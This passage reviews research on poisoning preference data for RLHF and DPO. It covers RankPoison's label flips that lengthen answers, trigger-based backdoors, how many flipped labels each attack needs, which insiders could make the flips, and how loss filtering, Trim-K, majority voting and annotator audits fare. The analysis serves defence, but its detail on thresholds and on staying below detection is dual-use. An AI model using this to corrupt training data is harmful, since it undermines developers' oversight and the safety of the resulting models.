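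Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a more general version of this point. If a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers a policy is likely to write, training is slow, however accurate the rankings are. In their tests on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave answers similar scores improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models with a wider spread of scores.

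This explanation would fit the result for a single pass, because a reward model trained for less time has usually had less chance to widen the gaps between its scores. It would also fit Wang and colleagues' finding that extra passes of PPO made the poisoned policy's answers even longer (and less often harmful). But they do not report the size of the score gaps, so the explanation remains a guess.

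The accuracy test is also limited to pairs from a fixed dataset, while during PPO the reward model scores whatever the policy writes. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on answers from other sources ranked 76% of pairs from those sources correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. The backdoored reward model might likewise rank the dataset's answers well but misjudge the longer answers the policy had started to write.

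### Other models, datasets and targets

Wang and colleagues repeated the main attack on a larger LLaMA model and on OPT-6.7B, an older open model. They also repeated it on the harmlessness part of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public preference data. Each row below compares an untampered model with one poisoned by RankPoison.

| Setting | Average length | Longer Length Ratio | Harmfulness Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
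| LLaMA-13B | 68.28 → 84.53 | 73.69% | 4.71% → 5.37% |
| hh-rlhf | 42.34 → 55.12 | 69.11% | 20.75% → 20.42% |
| OPT-6.7B | 54.58 → 60.89 | 50.20% | – |

The attack was better hidden with LLaMA-13B and with the hh-rlhf dataset than in the main experiment. Harmful answers hardly increased with LLaMA-13B and did not increase with hh-rlhf, although even the untampered model trained on hh-rlhf answered one prompt in five harmfully. The attack had much less effect on OPT-6.7B, where the reward model's length accuracy rose by barely a percentage point. Even with clean labels, 41% of OPT-6.7B's answers were harmful, so a safety comparison would have meant little.

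Making the model use exclamation marks was far easier than making it write longer answers. Their frequency in its responses rose from 1.70% to 76.31%. One reason may be that an exclamation mark takes only one token, so the policy can add it without straying far from the fine-tuned model, whereas a longer answer needs many new words. The exclamation marks are also much less stealthy, because anyone who read a few answers would notice them.

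Kusaka and colleagues reproduced the attack by flipping 5% of the labels with RankPoison, but trained with DPO instead of PPO. They measured how much longer each of the poisoned model's answers was than the untampered model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged these increases. On a smaller version of PKU-SafeRLHF, with about 74,000 pairs, the average increase was 44% for Phi-3.5-mini, 29% for Llama-2-7b and 25% for Llama-2-13b, with standard errors of one or two percentage points. The effect is about as large as with PPO, so using a separate reward model may weaken the attack less than Wang and colleagues feared.

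On hh-rlhf the increases in length ranged from 55% to 163%, but the standard errors for the two Llama models were 36 and 55 points. Very short answers may be the cause, since a few extra words can double or triple their length. Kusaka and colleagues measured only length, so only the original experiments support the claim that RankPoison largely preserves safety.

All these models are small, and most are old. The largest have 13 billion parameters, the most that Wang and colleagues had the resources to train. Their untampered LLaMA-7B wrote 63 tokens on average, so the attack added roughly one sentence. Qwen3-8B wrote more than 1,000 tokens on Li and colleagues' benchmark before any reinforcement learning. None of these experiments tested whether flipped labels would lengthen such long answers by a similar proportion.

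## How few labels are enough, and what protects preference data

Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, about 16,500, and also tried 1%, 3%, 10% and 20%. At 1%, about 3,300 labels, neither RankPoison nor Random Flip produced longer answers on even half of the test prompts. RankPoison first worked at 3%, about 9,900 labels. They call this the minimum, but they tested nothing between 1% and 3%, so the real threshold could be lower.

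The attack weakened when more than 5% of the labels were flipped. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Quality Filter's fixed 25% cut-off, which leaves RankPoison with too few pairs that differ much in length. This explains why extra flips would add little, but it doesn't quite explain a decline, because every extra flip still favours the longer answer. Perhaps so many contradictory labels pull the reward model's scores closer together, which would leave PPO with a weaker signal, but that is a guess.

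### Who could flip that many labels?

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which shares four authors with *RLHFPoison*, reports that only 70 annotators labelled the roughly 330,000 entries. If they split the work equally, each labelled about 4,700 entries, or 1.4% of the total. One dishonest annotator who reversed all their labels would therefore barely exceed the level at which RankPoison failed. Four could corrupt nearly 6% of the dataset, as Wu and colleagues point out.

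Four annotators who reverse nearly all their labels would not be carrying out RankPoison, because they would also flip the clear cases that the Quality Filter is meant to exclude. If annotators flipped only pairs that pass the filter, each would have about 1,200 to work with, and reaching 5% would take 14 annotators flipping every such pair. RankPoison flips only the fifth of these pairs with the largest differences in length. Those are probably spread across everyone's work, at around 240 per annotator, so reproducing the published attack from the inside would take almost the whole workforce.

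A labelling contractor is in a much better position because it can collect all the annotations before handing them over. Anyone who alters a public dataset and republishes it has a similar advantage. Wu and colleagues mention other routes, including fake accounts on crowdsourcing sites, bribed annotators and malware on annotators' devices, but these would usually reach only part of the data. In simulated robot control and Atari games, their own attacks weakened fairly slowly as the attacker saw less of the dataset. It is unknown whether RankPoison would weaken as slowly.

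### Why other attacks seem to need fewer labels

Later papers report that much smaller percentages are enough. Wu and colleagues needed 0.3%, and *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.5%. Neither group tested RankPoison, and both percentages are for success at other tasks.

| Source | Attacker's goal | Training | Share of pairs poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
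| Wang and colleagues | Longer answers in general | Reward model and PPO | 3% (about 9,900) |
| Wu and colleagues | A high score for one chosen answer | Reward model only | 0.3% (about 90) |
| Wu and colleagues | A policy that gives one chosen answer | Full RLHF | 1% (about 300) |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger | DPO | 0.5% (about 212) |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Harmful answers without a trigger | DPO | 25% (about 10,600) |

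Wu and colleagues used a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF and targeted the answer that the clean reward model scored lowest. The poisoned reward model scored it above almost every other answer. They attribute this to the many identical answers in the dataset, which mean that a few dozen flips can cover most of the relevant pairs. In a separate test, they picked a target answer at random and trained a policy. The policy chose that answer less than 1% of the time with clean labels, 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped.

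RankPoison probably needs far more labels than an attack that promotes one answer because it has to change the model's answers to prompts of every kind, not just how the model treats one answer and its close copies. The number of labels needed also depends on the data. In two of Wu and colleagues' three robot-control tasks, the best promotion attack succeeded only about half the time even with 10% of the labels flipped.

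Pathmanathan and colleagues' 0.5% figure is for a backdoor attack, in which the attacker adds a trigger to the prompt as well as flipping the label. Their figure of about 4% for PPO comes from Rando and Tramèr's earlier experiments, not from a direct comparison. Pathmanathan and colleagues' own results suggest that the choice of pairs matters at least as much as the algorithm. After five passes over the data with DPO, poisoning a random 4% of pairs gave an average harmfulness rating of 3.43 out of 5, and poisoning a carefully chosen 0.5% gave 3.42. After two passes, the chosen 0.5% had hardly any more effect than random pairs.

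Without a trigger, their attack only flips labels, as RankPoison does, and it needed far more data. Flipping a selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. To make a model broadly harmful by flipping labels, an attacker has to outweigh all the honest labels that train it to do the opposite, whereas RankPoison mostly flips pairs whose honest labels have little effect on training.

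In work from November 2025, Kusaka and colleagues ask how few flips could have produced the same trained model as a given attack. In a reward model that is linear in fixed features, the labels affect the result only through a sum of the pairs' feature differences, so two sets of flips that change this sum equally produce the same model. When there are many more pairs than features, a smaller set of flips can often replace a larger one.

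They also prove a lower limit. Let $\delta$ be a list with one entry per pair, which is zero unless the attack flips that pair's label and $\pm1$ if it does. Let $P$ be the projection that keeps the part of the list that affects the model. Any other attack $\zeta$ with the same effect must satisfy $P\zeta = P\delta$, and therefore

$$\|P\delta\|_2^2 = \langle P\delta, \zeta\rangle \le \|P\delta\|_\infty\,\|\zeta\|_1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|\zeta\|_1 \ge \frac{\|P\delta\|_2^2}{\|P\delta\|_\infty}$$

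Here $\|\zeta\|_1$ is the number of flips, $\|P\delta\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $P\delta$, and $\|P\delta\|_\infty$ is its largest entry in absolute value. The limit applies to reproducing one particular reward model. It doesn't give the fewest flips needed to make answers longer by a given amount, which an attacker might care about more.

Kusaka and colleagues tested RankPoison using DPO, starting with 5% of the labels flipped. Their method needed 8% to 13% fewer flips on PKU-SafeRLHF and 20% to 30% fewer on hh-rlhf, which reduced the share of labels flipped to between 3.5% and 4.6%. The smaller attacks lengthened answers about as much as before on PKU-SafeRLHF, but less on hh-rlhf, where the average increase for Phi-3.5-mini fell from 55% to 27%. Their main results don't include plain RankPoison at the lower ratios, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving comes from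 choosing better flips. The method saved no flips on a dataset of 3,820 pairs. They held out a fifth of those pairs for testing, which left fewer training pairs than any of the models has features.

These results don't establish a single safe percentage of dishonest labels. That RankPoison fails at 1% does not show that 1% is harmless.

### Removing the pairs with the highest loss

A common defence against data poisoning is to train a model once, discard the examples it fits worst and train again. Wang and colleagues tried this by dropping the 5% of pairs with the highest loss. The Longer Length Ratio fell from 73.10% to 65.31%. The average answer fell from 85.63 to 76.83 tokens, which removed about two fifths of the extra length over the untampered model's 63.10. However, the Harmfulness Ratio rose from 9.90% to 11.96%, so filtering made the model less safe.

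The likely reason, though Wang and colleagues did not test it, is that RankPoison's flips don't have a high loss. If the two answers in a pair score 0.2 points apart, the loss with a flipped label is only about 0.8. If the reward model gets a pair wrong by two points, the honest label has a loss of 2.1. The filter would therefore remove the honest label first, and such labels may teach the model about harms it hasn't yet learned to recognise. Training on the poisoned data also teaches the reward model to favour length, which lowers the loss on the flipped labels further.

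Wang and colleagues did not train an unpoisoned model on filtered data, so they can't separate the filter's own effects from its effect on the attack. Dropping the hardest 5% of pairs might make any model more harmful. It might also shorten answers without removing many flips, since the reward model's length accuracy fell only from 50.17% to 49.45%.

Wu and colleagues tested three defences on their language-model attack with 0.3% of the labels flipped:

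- A loss filter removed one and a half times as many pairs as the attacker had flipped, a number that a real developer would not know.
- A spectral filter looked for pairs whose internal representations stood out from the rest.
- ALIBI, a method from privacy research, added random noise to the labels so that no single label counted for much, then estimated the true labels from the noisy ones.

None of these defenses made a significant difference. ALIBI did better on Amazon product ratings, where it cut the success rate of a promotion attack from 100% to about 60% when 10% of the labels were flipped. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that spectral filtering did not work on their backdoor, because the poisoned examples didn't separate from the clean ones even at 5% poisoning.

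### Trim-K: removing the pairs that could do the most damage

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, from October 2026, proposes a defence for DPO called Trim-K. It gives each pair the score $s = \beta\|v\|$, where $v$ is the difference between the two answers' features and $\beta$ is DPO's penalty strength. It then removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the developer expects, without trying to identify the flipped labels. In a log-linear policy, the simplified kind that Yang and colleagues studied, the score equals the amount a flip would shift the pair's gradient. Flipping the label reverses $v$ but doesn't change its length, so the developer can compute the correct score from poisoned data.

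The method comes with a guarantee. If the dataset has $N$ pairs and the attacker flipped at most $K$ of them, then

$$\|\nabla \tilde F - \nabla F\| \;\le\; B + \frac{K}{N-K}\,s_{\max}$$

where $\nabla F$ is the gradient on the full clean dataset and $\nabla\tilde F$ is the gradient on the trimmed, poisoned one. $B$ is the error from throwing away honest pairs, and $s_{\max}$ is the highest score left after trimming. As long as the policy's weights stay within a bounded region, a further result limits how far the policy can drift from the clean one, however long training lasts. Both results hold for any choice of up to $K$ flips, even by an attacker who knows about the defence. But they only cap the damage, and trimming can still do worse than no defence at all.

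The main experiments used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. The table shows the KL divergence from a policy trained on clean data, so lower is better. The penalty is an extra term that keeps the weights close to those of the reference policy.

| Defence | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Targeted attack | Random pairs flipped |
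|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 0.289 | 0.041 |
| Trim-K | 0.018 | 0.335 | 0.039 |
| Penalty only | 0.109 | 0.130 | 0.087 |
| Trim-K and penalty | 0.080 | 0.118 | 0.092 |

The fall from 0.155 to 0.018 is the best case for Trim-K, because the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that it removes. In the targeted attack, which pushes the policy towards one the attacker has chosen, Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped pairs along with many unflipped ones, and did worse than no defence. Combining Trim-K with the penalty gave a 9.3% improvement over the penalty alone, so most of the gain over undefended DPO came from the penalty. Two older methods, designed for shifts in the data rather than attacks, did slightly better than the combination, at 0.103 and 0.107.

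RankPoison flips far fewer labels, and under small attacks the defence can leave the policy further from the clean one than no defence would. In further targeted attacks on three smaller datasets, flipping 5% of the labels made undefended DPO diverge from the clean policy by only 0.010 to 0.015, on a simpler version of the same measure. With Trim-K and the penalty, the divergence was 0.024 to 0.039. The defence clearly outperformed undefended DPO on all three datasets only when 20% or more of the labels were flipped.

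Trim-K has a better chance than a loss filter of catching the pairs RankPoison flips, because it does not depend on the gap between the two answers' reward scores. Two answers can be nearly tied in reward and still have very different features, and RankPoison selects pairs that differ greatly in length. Whether Trim-K would catch them depends largely on whether the features represent length. The Trim-K experiments took features from a small text encoder that reads at most 256 tokens, which might produce similar features for two refusals of different lengths. The features of a refusal and a set of criminal instructions would probably be very different, so Trim-K could remove the pairs that teach safety and keep RankPoison's flips. Trim-K's creators did not test it on RankPoison.

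The guarantee also does not extend to full language models, where a flip's effect changes during training. In an encouraging but preliminary test on a neural network with only eight hidden units, Trim-K and the penalty together did 18.7% better than the penalty alone when 30% of the labels were flipped.

### Checking labels before training

Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the work over many annotators and taking a majority vote of several labels for each pair. Commonly, very few annotators label the same query in a dataset. A majority vote works well on clear cases, since two honest annotators outvote a dishonest one. But RankPoison flips near-ties, where honest votes are close to coin tosses. If one of three annotators is dishonest, that annotator gets the desired result on these pairs 75% of the time, compared with 50% if all three were honest and 100% if the dishonest annotator labelled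 the pair alone. Triple labelling therefore halves the attacker's influence on these pairs, at three times the cost.

Split votes also show the developer which pairs are near-ties. Dropping those pairs might defend against RankPoison better than dropping the pairs with the highest loss, and honest labels on near-ties seem to carry little information anyway. Wang and colleagues did not test this defense. A developer could also find near-ties with a reward model, but it would have to be trained on trusted labels, since a poisoned model might no longer score the flipped pairs as close.

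Audits of annotators should catch the cruder attacks. Four annotators out of 70 would have to reverse almost 90% of their labels to flip 5% of the total, and a few dozen test questions with obvious answers would expose them. Fourteen annotators who flipped only suitable near-ties would pass that test. But they would still be reversing a quarter of their labels, always in favour of the longer answer, so counting how often each annotator chooses the longer answer should make them stand out. Neither check would catch someone who edited the finished file, because the flips would be spread evenly over everyone's work. The developer would need to compare the file with the annotators' original submissions to detect those edits.

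Strategyproof aggregation, a more theoretical idea, combines people's reports by a rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting. A simple example is taking the median. If five people score an answer and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own, exaggerating can move the average in the direction they want, but not the median. However, the median ignores strong minority opinions. Suppose three annotators give an answer 5 out of 5 and two give it 0 because they noticed a dangerous instruction. The average is 3, which is low enough to suggest a problem, but the median is 5. The developer also has to collect several opinions on the same answers or train a separate reward model for each annotator. And the rule only removes the incentive to lie about one's preferences, so it still counts the vote of a saboteur who really does want longer answers.

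Developers can avoid preference labels where a program can check the model's answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with a known solution or running tests on code. An attacker then has no preference labels to flip, but could still tamper with the solutions or tests. This approach doesn't help with the harmlessness labels that RankPoison attacks, because no simple program can decide which of two refusals is better. Developers who use checkable rewards for most of their training may still need human preferences for safety and tone. If that leaves them with a smaller preference dataset, an attacker needs fewer flips to reach 5% of it, but the developers can also more easily have several people label every pair.
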